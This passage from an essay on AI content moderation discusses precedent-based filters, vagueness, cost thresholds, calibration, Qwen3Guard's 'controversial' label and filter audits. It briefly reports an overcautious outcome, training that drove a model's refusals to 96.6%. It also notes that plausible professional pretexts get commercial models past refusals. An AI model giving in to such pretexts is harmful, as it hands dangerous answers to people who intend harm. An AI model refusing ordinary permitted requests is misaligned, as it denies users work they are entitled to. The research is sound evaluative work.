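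Until then, the precedent binds. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that judges must sometimes follow earlier decisions they disagree with. Nothing requires a model to follow past posts that it merely reads in a prompt. Even in law the duty has limits. In its 2022 decision ending the constitutional right to abortion, the Supreme Court called it a "norm but not an inexorable command". The *Redrup* reversals were poor precedents because they bound lower courts without giving a reason that a judge could apply or distinguish.

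### Reasoning by analogy

Caputo compares judges with AI models, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In Sunstein's account, lawyers compare a new case with decided ones and rarely begin with a general theory of justice. They look for a "low-level principle" that explains the earlier outcomes and is just broad enough to settle the new case. For example, the principle might be that internet services should treat minors differently from adults. People can accept it without agreeing on why minors are different, which Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement".

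The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that judges should start with candidate theories, discard those that do not fit past cases, and choose the remaining one that best justifies the law morally. A moderation team that followed Dworkin would have to agree on the purpose of its ban on explicit images. Sunstein's method only requires the team to agree that a new photograph resembles an old one in a way that matters, which is more realistic for people who have clear cases but no definition.

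Caputo thinks each method needs the other, and suggests using decided cases to give specific meaning to the broad principles, such as fairness, that developers write for their models. Caputo offers no experimental evidence for this proposal, but has begun working with the University of Washington researchers whose case-based approach the essay discusses.

### Making past decisions binding

Two of those researchers, Chen and Zhang, released the first version of Case Law Grounding in 2023. For each new item, a program retrieves the 15 most similar past decisions. A person or a language model marks each of these decisions as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common verdict among the precedents becomes the decision, and the closest case breaks a tie.

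They tested this on removal decisions from three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings from two groups of people, one made up of people who had personally been targets of toxic posts. In four of the five groups, both people and GPT-4 Turbo matched the group's own verdicts significantly more often when they applied precedents than when they applied written rules. Accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for GPT-4 Turbo. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct in personal disputes.

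The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reviewing the same 15 cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. Evidently, people often did not follow the cases they had just said applied. In r/AmItheAsshole, the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than the rule-based ones, so binding people to precedents does not always help.

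The study was small, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from only ten comments. The comparison also gave precedents an advantage, because the correct answers were the communities' own removals and the groups' own ratings. Old decisions from the same source reflected habits that the published rules left out. Both rating groups were given the same list of rules, which could not reflect any difference between them. The results show that precedents help to predict what a group will decide, but not whether the group decides well.

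Past decisions are little help with questions that nobody has faced yet. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed writing the missing cases. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI model about the law, and asked 20 legal experts which facts would change how the model should respond. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data, the experts wanted to know where the company operated and whether minors played its games. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the question that differed in a single fact, such as whether advertisers also collected data. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate possible responses to each version, from a refusal to a detailed answer.

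If people's verdicts change between two versions of a case, the altered fact probably matters, so such pairs can show how far a precedent extends. Feng and colleagues described the process but did not test whether a model with a repository of such cases behaves better.

### An editable library

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter from Meta that checks prompts to generative AI. For each new prompt, the filter retrieves the two most similar safe prompts and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library, along with a short explanation of each label. A model trained to use these examples and explanations then classifies the new prompt. Another language model wrote the explanations after the library prompts were labelled, so they may not match the labellers' reasons.

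Developers can change the filter's behaviour by editing the library. On an unfamiliar set of prompts, the filter's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.23. Adding 1,691 examples from that set and one other raised it to 0.79 without retraining. The score rose as more examples were added. It was 0.24 with none, 0.50 with 212 and 0.68 with all 1,691, averaged over the original prompts and versions disguised with typos and similar tricks.

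To test how closely the model followed its precedents, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The model almost always followed precedents for blocking, switching to "unsafe" on 99.5% of safe prompts, but it switched to "safe" on only 12.3% of unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. A filter might therefore keep blocking medical images even after a developer added them to such a library as permitted exceptions.

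### How CaseLaw decides

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, avoid this problem by leaving the final decision to a vote among the precedents. They work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company, and published their system in November 2026. Its basic design resembles that of *Case as Judge*:

1. A model called NoteCap turns a post's text, images, video and sound into a description with five fields. These are a few suspicious passages in the original words, the core claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint.
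2. Another model converts the description into a list of numbers, and the program finds the 16 library cases whose numbers are most similar.
3. Each of these cases votes for its own verdict, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold stored with that case.
4. The verdict with the most votes wins. In a tie, the program picks the verdict whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average.
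5. If no case reaches its threshold, or the tie remains, a person decides.

The builders set each case's threshold by checking, on separate labelled posts, how many violations the case helps to catch and how many harmless posts it causes the system to flag. A case whose hostility is only implied gets a high threshold, so it counts only towards decisions on posts that closely match it.

The following hypothetical post has five neighbours instead of 16:

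| Case | Similarity to the post | Case's threshold | Verdict | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.85 | Violating | Yes |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | Allowed | No |
| C | 0.86 | 0.80 | Violating | Yes |
| D | 0.80 | 0.85 | Allowed | No |
| E | 0.79 | 0.75 | Allowed | Yes |

A majority vote of all five cases would allow the post by 3 to 2. Weighting the votes by similarity would not change this, since the "allowed" cases total 2.47 and the "violating" ones 1.77. But B and D fall short of their thresholds, so the program excludes them and blocks the post by 2 to 1. It therefore ignores B, the second most similar case, while counting E, the least similar.

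The thresholds can therefore matter as much as the verdicts. If the builders lowered B's threshold to 0.88, the vote would be tied 2 to 2. The program would still block the post, because the violating cases have a higher average similarity (0.885) than B and E (0.835). It would allow the post only if D's threshold were also lowered to 0.80.

Lu and colleagues store a reason with each case for people who later audit a decision, but the reason doesn't affect the vote. The thresholds are a crude version of how lawyers distinguish cases, since they exclude a precedent for being too far away rather than for any particular difference.

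### Changing the policy

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 public posts that touch on antagonism between men and women. Twenty moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The researchers drew on 40,000 posts for the library and used the rest to set thresholds and test the system. They then simulated a policy change that added four exemptions, including one for people who express regret over a lost relationship and one for people who describe an individual factually. The exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%.

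The table shows precision and recall in percent, averaged over the four risk levels.

| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Model with examples from a frozen library | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |

CaseLaw lost one or two points while the other methods lost 11 to 14, but CaseLaw had received the new verdicts. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in its library got new labels. The frozen library kept its old labels by design. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they relabelled Class-RAG's library or retrained the fine-tuned model. They used the exemptions only to relabel posts and did not give them to any of the methods.

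A rough calculation suggests that the rivals were still applying the old policy. A method that did so would keep its old accuracy on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same and get nearly all the others wrong, apart from a few where an old mistake happened to match the new label. The fine-tuned model's recall would then fall from 76.6% to about 61%, plus a point or two for those matches. It actually fell to 65.6%. The same calculation gives about 54% for the frozen library, almost exactly its score, and about 64% for Class-RAG, which scored 66.1%.

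Class-RAG may have performed poorly even with new labels, because the exemptions lower a post's risk level and, in Meta's experiment, the model rarely followed precedents for lowering it.

A fair test would retrain the fine-tuned model on the same new labels, or give every method the exemptions in writing. Until someone runs that test, CaseLaw's lead of about five points over Class-RAG before the policy change is a better guide to its advantage than the later scores. The later scores do show that CaseLaw can be adapted to a new policy just by relabelling cases. In practice, moderators would first have to find the affected cases by searching for keywords and for posts similar to a few examples. The experiment hardly tested that step, because the benchmark already had labels under both policies for every post.

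### Why similar cases helped here and hurt on Bluesky

On ModerationBench, showing models the most similar past posts made them flag many more harmless ones, yet CaseLaw depends entirely on similar cases. Lu and colleagues varied their library in ways that help to explain the difference. They report F1 averaged over the four risk levels:

| Library | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 40,000 cases, equal numbers for each label, no near-duplicates | 83.8 |
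| Only 1,000 cases | 64.0 |
| Most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest | 69.3 |
| Three-quarters of the cases have near-duplicates | 69.5 |

The balance of safe and violating examples is probably a large part of the answer, since the Bluesky prompts contained nine violating examples for every safe one. Class-RAG avoids this imbalance by always retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

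The labels were also better at Xiaohongshu. Moderators checked a random tenth of each batch and redid the work unless they agreed on more than 95% of it. By contrast, the human labellers in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* rejected about 16% of Bluesky's past labels. Dataset size seems less likely to explain the difference. The researchers had collected 11.9 million Bluesky labels, which gave them plenty of violating posts but too few permitted posts close to the line.

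The way a post was described before searching for similar ones also made a large difference. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, Lu and colleagues found that precision for safe posts was 66% with the raw content, 73% with a summary and 86% with NoteCap's five fields. The raw content of two posts may match because both contain the same insult, even if one author is quoting it and the other means it. A description of the claim and the type of expression is more likely to separate them.

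Finally, the systems use the cases differently. CaseLaw counts votes, while the models on ModerationBench read the examples and then decided freely, as Chen and Zhang's participants did in their own verdicts. Models also vary in how well they use examples. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read text but return only a choice or a score. It used five benchmarks, including a version of ModerationBench with captions instead of images, and usually supplied the five nearest precedents. With precedents, Jev generally became better at telling harmful content from harmless. Laya often just flagged more or fewer items, as if its threshold had moved, without getting better at telling them apart.

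### Objections and replies

Precedents can repeat old errors. Chen and Zhang treat past judgments as a reliable source of truth, so a mistaken case counts toward the decision every time it is retrieved. CaseLaw can also add its own mistakes to the library. The system logs posts it has handled, and moderators admit a batch if a sample shows at least 95% agreement with the recorded labels. A batch of 10,000 could bring in about 500 wrong labels. Scattered errors do little harm when 16 cases vote, but the system's errors probably cluster around the same kinds of borderline post, where they can outvote the correct cases.

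A platform can, however, overrule a precedent. The corrected label counts from the next vote, whereas removing the influence of a wrong label in ordinary training data usually means retraining the classifier. This advantage depends on somebody noticing the mistake.

Similarity may also track the wrong feature. Sunstein concedes that reasoning by analogy cannot itself supply a theory of which resemblances are relevant.

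Chen and Zhang deal with this by having a person or a model reject cases that look similar but do not apply. CaseLaw relies on five fields that somebody had to choose, and the audience is not among them. The children's drawing app and the surgeons' image library would therefore retrieve the same neighbours for the same image, and would need separate libraries with different labels. Feng and colleagues asked experts which facts matter. Caputo objects that this limits the category to distinctions the experts think of, and would rather have a model vary the cases freely and let the public discuss them. That might uncover a distinction the experts missed, but a model without guidance could also produce many variations that nobody cares about.

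The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a library of past cases can hide a rule nobody has defended. Suppose moderators have for years removed angry posts by women a little more readily than angry posts by men. Nobody wrote that rule, and few people would argue for it, but every vote among those cases applies it. If a written policy contained the rule, users could at least read it and object.

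Sunstein replies that general principles can hide just as much. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein thinks Holmes went wrong by reasoning from such a broad principle without testing it against narrower ones that could also explain the earlier cases. On this view, people who disagree about principles can still check each other's judgments on particular cases.

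This works fairly well in courts, where judges publish narrow reasons that other judges can test. It is a weaker defence of CaseLaw, where no one has to say what the cases on the winning side have in common. Moderators could write a reason for each case they admit and regularly compare the reasons with the votes. If no stated reason explained why the women's posts lost, the platform would have to relabel them or defend the difference openly.

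## What to do with an output that cannot be placed

Moderators sometimes know everything about a post and its precedents and still can't say whether it breaks the rules. CaseLaw sends any post that its precedents don't settle to a person, but that person may be just as unsure. The filter must still either pass the post or hold it back while people decide.

### Is there an answer to find?

More information settles some doubtful cases but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who may or may not look obese, until his mother calculates his body mass index. He is a relative borderline case, meaning that one way of checking leaves the question open but another can settle it. An absolute borderline case stays doubtful whatever anyone finds out. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, no investigation will show whether that counts as decapitating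 him. An explicit photograph may be a relative case if nobody has checked whether it comes from a medical textbook, while an art film can remain doubtful after everyone has watched it and read about its maker.

Epistemicists hold that even absolute borderline cases have a right answer, because every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. Suppose "explicit" applies to images above 6.31 on some scale. A labeller who calls an image at 6.32 explicit is right, but only by luck, because they would have said the same of an image at 6.31 and been wrong. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that this is why we cannot know where such boundaries are. On this view, a forced yes or no in an absolute borderline case is either correct or incorrect, but nobody can check which.

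Other philosophers think there is no fact of the matter. Supervaluationists, for example, count a statement as true only if it holds on every acceptable way of making its words precise. If some acceptable ways of making "explicit" precise include the image and others exclude it, "this image is explicit" is neither true nor false. A labeller who has to answer anyway is choosing where to draw the line, and a colleague who draws it elsewhere hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

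The philosopher Scott Soames thinks judges should care whether a vague word has a hidden boundary. Silk describes his argument in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*. It applies Hart's rule against vehicles in the park to skateboards. If there is no fact about whether a skateboard is a vehicle, the judge can consult the rule's purpose, and allow skateboards if the town wanted less pollution but ban them if it wanted less crowded paths. If there is a hidden boundary, Soames argues, the judge must guess which side skateboards are probably on, whatever the purpose. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may help fix the boundary, so evidence about the purpose is also evidence about where the boundary lies.

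Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, argues that it should make no difference to a judge whether a case has no right answer or one that can't be known, since the judge has to rule either way. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt had suggested that a judge who believes there is a right answer will study the case for longer. Schiffer sees no reason why a judge who doesn't would give up sooner, and he seems right. Moderators are in the same position, so they should look for missing context first and, if the doubt remains, decide on other grounds.

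### What each mistake costs

The obvious grounds are the consequences of being wrong. Let p be the probability that an output violates the policy, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and passing is a mistake with probability p. Blocking therefore has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × c(wrong block) < p × c(wrong pass)

Solving for p gives the rule:

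block when p > c(wrong block) / (c(wrong block) + c(wrong pass))

If a wrong pass is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and if the reverse is true, it is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so a developer does not have to put a monetary value on either mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the best decision can go against the more likely answer. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

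The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that about one in ten of the items that score 0.1 really is a violation. Training data can easily upset this. Suppose half of the training items were violations, but violations make up only a share b of real traffic. If the two groups are otherwise unchanged, Elkan's correction for a score of p is

b × p / (b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p))

When b is 1%, a score of 0.9 means a probability of only 0.083. A developer with a probability threshold of 0.1 should let that item pass, but would block it by mistake if they treated the raw score as the probability.

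Thresholds in use therefore reveal little about how serious anyone thinks mistakes are. *PGuard* (2026), a filter for models that handle text and images, has thresholds between 10% and 99% for its risk categories. For one health category, three versions built on the same base model use 41%, 65% and 99% when they check text answers. A mistake is presumably equally serious in all three, so the same score must mean different things in each.

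### When people are split

Even a calibrated score of 0.5 is ambiguous. The model may lack information about the item, or it may correctly predict that half of all people would object. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows how people can split this way even if none of them is unsure. If each person has a sharp cut-off for "tall", and the cut-offs are normally distributed around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, half of people will call a 180 cm man tall and 84% will call a 185 cm man tall.

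Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses the share of people who called a comment toxic as the probability in the cost rule. Yadav notes that a value near 0.5 then means people disagree over values, not that there is an even chance of an objective mistake. This turns the cost rule into a voting rule, so with a threshold of 0.1, the filter blocks any comment that more than a tenth of people called toxic.

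Calibrating scores on majority labels hides such splits. If 30% of labellers would flag an item, its majority label is "allowed", so the calibration pushes its score towards 0 and the item passes. A score of 0.3 would have put it over the threshold of 0.1. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data in which one group of items had a 70–30 split. A standard correction reduced the calibration error measured against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against individual verdicts from 6.26% to 9.64%. Calibrating on individual verdicts can correct this, and in the paper's experiments on real and simulated labels, one randomly chosen verdict per item worked about as well as all the verdicts.

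In a cyberbullying example from *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), five people split 2–3 over the severity of one comment. A model trained on the spread of verdicts roughly reproduced the split, while an ordinary model with rescaled scores put nearly all its weight on one answer. But a correct overall split can still mislead. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) warns that one set of votes may combine groups with quite different views, as the votes on the reclaimed slur did.

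### Paying for a person's judgment

A classifier can also decline to decide, which researchers call selective classification. *READY or Not* (2026) traces the idea to an early rule by Chow for when a classifier should do this. Yadav's version assigns a fixed penalty to human review. The table applies it to the earlier example, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong block, 9 for a wrong pass and 0.5 for a review.

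| Probability of violation | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.50 | Pass |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.80 | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Block |

Review has the lowest expected loss at probabilities between 0.056 and 0.5. If each review added a loss of 0.9 or more, review would never be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If their mistakes add 0.3 to the loss from each review, the range shrinks to between 0.089 and 0.2. *READY or Not* therefore evaluates the human reviewers as part of the system, instead of treating every referral as a success.

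Yadav tested how to choose which items to refer, using 142,658 online comments and a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model's uncertainty did not predict human disagreement. Its ROC AUC for finding the most disputed quarter of comments was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Yadav then asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain its answers were. This raised the AUC to 0.75, but the advantage disappeared on hate speech from another platform, where the AUC was 0.52.

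The ranking was reversed when the aim was to reduce penalties. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for a wrong pass, 1 for a wrong block and 0.5 for a review. Referring the comments with the least certain scores gave an average penalty of 0.504 across different amounts of review. Referring those with the most undecided answers gave 0.542, about the same as choosing at random (0.546).

Most of this follows from the arithmetic. With those losses the threshold is 0.167, where even the better automatic decision has an expected loss of 0.83. For a comment that splits people evenly, blocking has an expected loss of only 0.5, so a review saves nothing. The model's raw scores also happened to help, because a score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of people objecting, fairly close to the threshold. A developer with calibrated scores should refer the items with the highest expected loss, but one who wants people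 to settle disputed value questions has to refer the items people disagree about, which saves less.

Inconsistent decisions can also trigger a referral. The system in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) sends a post to review if the filter treats it differently in plain English and in a mixture of languages. The content is the same, so the two decisions cannot both be right. This check misses posts that the filter gets wrong in both versions.

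Outsiders can rarely tell how much human review a platform does. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimates it from labeling delays, assuming that labels applied within seconds are automatic and those that take hours or days involve people. It found a clear division between fast and slow labels, but some of the slow ones may have been automatic labels that waited in a queue.

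### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

A filter can give such an output a third label instead of withholding a verdict. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a filter that labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Controversial content is content whose harmfulness may depend on context or may be judged differently from one application to another. Developers then choose whether to treat it as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting).

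The team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one model was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and the team called any item on which the pair disagreed "controversial". A "controversial" item is therefore one whose classification changes with the balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data. People may well disagree about many of these items too, but the team did not ask people which items were controversial.

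The table shows F1 scores in percent for the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on English prompts.

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven English sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Choosing the right setting raises the score by 12 to 15 points on three of these sets, which suggests that their makers drew the line in different places. The team's reported average of 90.0 uses the better setting for each set. With either setting fixed, the average falls just below the 87.0 of a rival filter, PolyGuard. A developer who can test both settings on a sample of labelled traffic can reasonably choose the better one, but doing so in the published comparison makes the team's filter look better than it should.

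A smaller version trained without the third label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, compared with 80.9 for the loose setting and 66.2 for the strict one. However, the two-label model had only one setting, and moving its threshold might have produced much of the loose setting's gain.

A developer also cannot assume that one setting always works best for a given language or type of content. On the English part of RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the strict setting scored 92.1 and the loose one 74.8. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) ran the same filter on another multilingual test, where the loose setting scored higher in English, 89.4 to 81.1.

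The settings differed much less when the filter checked answers. The Qwen team suggests that some policies let a doubtful request through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others block the request.

### Changing the answer or asking the user

An AI model can write a different answer when its first cannot be placed, whereas a court could not edit *The Lovers*. The Qwen team's experiments give some idea of how often this might work. The team used Qwen3Guard to train a small model, first rewarding only output the filter classified as safe, so "controversial" output counted as a failure. With the model's reasoning mode off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

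A second version of the training also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The resulting model refused only 5.3% of the time, yet WildGuard, another filter, classified 98.1% of its answers as safe, up from 64.7% before training. A larger Qwen model classified 86.5% as safe. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of the first version's refusals were reasonable, but the second version shows that a model can often avoid a harmful answer without refusing.

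A model or platform can also leave the content alone and add a warning. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) studies the warnings that models attach when they discuss books people have tried to ban, and finds that models vary in how they warn. Bluesky has labels that warn about a post or hide it, as well as labels that remove it. A warning suits material that some readers want and others would rather avoid. It does little about instructions for a weapon, because the reader may be the one who intends harm.

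Asking the user about the purpose of a request can settle a relative borderline case if the user tells the truth. But the study of restricted books cites evidence that commercial models often answer sensitive questions they would otherwise refuse when the user gives a plausible professional reason, and someone who wants a dangerous answer can learn to give such a reason. In an absolute borderline case, even an honest reply does not resolve the doubt.

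Appeals let users supply context after a block, and reviewers spend time only on blocks that somebody disputes. But appeals mostly correct wrongful blocks, because the people who appeal are those whose requests or posts the filter blocked. Someone harmed by an answer that the filter wrongly passed may never learn of it.

### How the law assigns doubt

If none of this settles the matter, a default must, and the developer can write one into the policy. One of the moderation prompts in *Alignment Inertia* (2026) sets a strict standard of civility and includes the instruction "When in doubt, remove." Criminal law usually has the opposite default, though it has separate rules for doubts about facts, doubts about wording and hopelessly vague laws.

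Courts handle doubts about the facts through the burden of proof. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch, quoted in Law & Crime, the government must generally prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, every fact essential to a punishment. Under the cost rule, a court that thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only if the probability of guilt were above 0.9. Courts do not give jurors such a number, and Schiffer thinks that replacing "reasonable doubt" with an explicit criterion would be disastrous.

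When the meaning of a criminal law is in doubt, courts can apply the rule of lenity, which resolves the doubt in the defendant's favour. According to Ha, in the *Wake Forest Law Review Online*, the rule arose in seventeenth-century England to limit the spread of the death penalty. American courts now justify it on grounds of fair notice, the separation of powers and a presumption in favour of liberty, and they use it only after trying other methods of interpretation.

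The justices disagree about how much doubt a criminal law must leave before lenity resolves it in the defendant's favor. *Wooden v. United States* (2022) concerned a man who had committed several burglaries at one address in one night, and a law that imposed a longer sentence for crimes committed on different "occasions". The Court ruled for him. Justice Gorsuch wanted lenity to decide close cases whenever doubt remained, while Justice Kavanaugh would have reserved it for "grievous" ambiguity. SCOTUSblog reports that every federal appeals court has applied both standards.

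Courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to give fair warning. Schiffer's example is a ban on "abominable and detestable crimes against nature". Nobody could have learned from that wording that the ban covered oral sex between consenting adults. Under *Roth*, however, a few marginal cases are not enough to make a law void.

A developer has less reason than a criminal court to resolve every doubt in the user's favour, because blocking one answer is much milder than prison and wrongly allowing one can injure someone who never used the model. The case for lenity is stronger if a platform suspends people's accounts, especially when they could not have known the limit. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes that OpenAI publishes its moderation categories but not the boundary for a decision. Developers could also separate kinds of doubt, as courts do, by seeking context when facts are missing,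 reading unclear wording narrowly until someone rewrites it, and not using a hopelessly vague category for automatic blocking.

### Does a third label only move the problem?

A filter with the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" has two borders instead of one, and both are vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "borderline" has borderline cases too, so adding categories between true and false only postpones drawing a sharp line. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury said "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it" about theories with many degrees of truth.

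Adding a "review" category creates a new border with "keep", and prejudice can affect the outcome of cases near it. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, includes a moderation case written to fall between the two. Someone had made an offhand comment at a public meeting, several people had felt uncomfortable, and the post had received 12 reports. The rules did not clearly require either verdict, so changing the speaker's apparent identity could show whether it affected the recommendation.

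People find such borders hard to see. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted image-based conversations with AI models into five levels of safety, mostly by how much three existing filters agreed. They then asked people which of two items was riskier. When the items came from neighbouring levels, people's choices matched the intended order 61.8% of the time and reversed it 15.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. When the items were at least two levels apart, the figures were 80.2% and 5.8%.

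The second pair of figures supports the other side. With a middle label between "safe" and "unsafe", an item has to be mislabelled by two levels before the filter confuses them, and people seldom make mistakes that large. Defenders of many degrees of truth have a similar reply to Sainsbury. They argue that one straight line is a poor model of a circle, but a polygon gets closer with each added side.

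Under the penalties in the earlier example, a third label is also worthwhile if it leads to human review. Wrongly labelling a violation as doubtful carries a penalty of 0.5, instead of 9 for letting it through. For a harmless item, the penalty is 0.5 instead of 1 for blocking it. An item that passes at the lower of the new borders still has a 5.6% chance of being a violation, compared with 10% at the old border.

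These savings depend on treating the middle items differently from both the safe and the unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues tested their filter on data with only two labels, they had to choose a threshold again, and on their own test set they counted the middle level as unsafe. A developer who sets Qwen3Guard to strict or loose also ends up with only two categories. The third label then only lets the developer choose whether the middle items count as safe or unsafe. That choice is still useful when a children's drawing app and a surgeons' image library share a filter.

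## Auditing a filter without a definition

Suppose the surgeons' image library has chosen its setting and wants to know whether the filter now works. With a definition of "explicit", an auditor could apply it to a sample of images and count the filter's mistakes. Without one, the auditor can still check several things:

- Agreement: does the filter reach the same verdicts as a named panel of people?
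- Like treatment: does it give the same verdict on items that differ only in something irrelevant?
- Stability: does the verdict stay the same if someone rewords a text without changing its meaning?
- Response to a rule: if the auditor changes the policy in a stated way, does the verdict change when it should?
- Errors on legitimate material: how often does the filter block a particular kind of content that the operator wants to keep, such as clinical photographs?

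A filter can do well on some of these checks while being consistently wrong. The table gives the results for two bad filters.

| Check | Filter that blocks all nudity | Filter that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a panel | Fails, if the sample contains enough permitted nudity | Fails, if the auditor looks at recall |
| Like treatment | Passes | Passes |
| Stability under rewording | Passes | Passes |
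| Response to a changed rule | Fails | Fails |
| Errors on clinical photographs | Fails | Passes |

Like treatment and stability can therefore expose a bad filter, but they cannot show that a filter is good.

### Who is on the panel

The auditor has to name the panel because the result depends on who is on it. If the panel's members think all nudity is pornographic, a filter that blocks all nudity gets a perfect score. A second panel can catch such a mistake, as the Supreme Court did in *Jenkins* when the justices watched the film and overruled the jury.

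Panel members also need to judge independently. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) analyses systems like X's Community Notes, in which users rate notes that other users have added to posts. If the platform rewards raters for agreeing with the eventual consensus, they have a reason to report the verdict they expect from others instead of their own. This incentive is strongest on controversial content, where an auditor most needs honest answers. A high kappa could then mean only that the panel members are good at predicting one another.

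### Changing the words or the rule

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six filters on reworded answers from an AI model. In one example, a filter gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. With the larger version of Llama Guard 3, at least one rewording reversed the verdict on 83% of answers with middling scores, half of those the filter had confidently called unsafe, and only 0.25% of those it had confidently called safe. A small language model wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the meaning, so some reversals may be correct responses to a real change in meaning.

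Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to give every rewording of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the filters' labels became much more stable, but accuracy on a separate test fell slightly. The training had pushed scores towards "safe", and a filter that labels everything safe gives all rewordings the same label.

A test that changes the rule is harder to pass by accident. The auditor can pair one item with two conflicting policies, as in CoPE's training data. Nobody has to define pornography to see that a clinical photograph should pass only under the policy that permits medical nudity. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 265 images, nearly all of which some policies allow and others forbid. It reports F1 and a paired score, both out of 100. The paired score rewards a model only for correctly changing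 its verdict on the same image when the policy changes.

| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained on such pairs | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The small Qwen model had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, although it almost never changed its verdict correctly. F1 can mislead because a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1. If half the items are violations, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

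*LPG* (2026) describes a simpler version of the check, which deletes only the rule that an item breaks. The item should then pass. Items passed 82% of the time with a Qwen model that reasons before answering, 64% with the same model without reasoning, and 36% with DynaGuard, a specialised filter. The auditor also has to confirm that the model blocked the item before the deletion. Without reasoning, the Qwen model had an F1 of only 27% under the full policy, so it may have already been passing many of these items.

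Some rule changes should not affect the verdict, and *SingGuard* (2026) includes such cases in its test set. Without them, a filter that reversed its verdict after every rule change would score well on the test.

Even a filter that passes all these tests may misclassify borderline items. Like CoPE's policies, Song and colleagues' rules leave little room for interpretation. They depend on features such as exposed genitals or a medical setting, and all three models that described the images agreed on 97.5% of these features.

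### Too few violations to count

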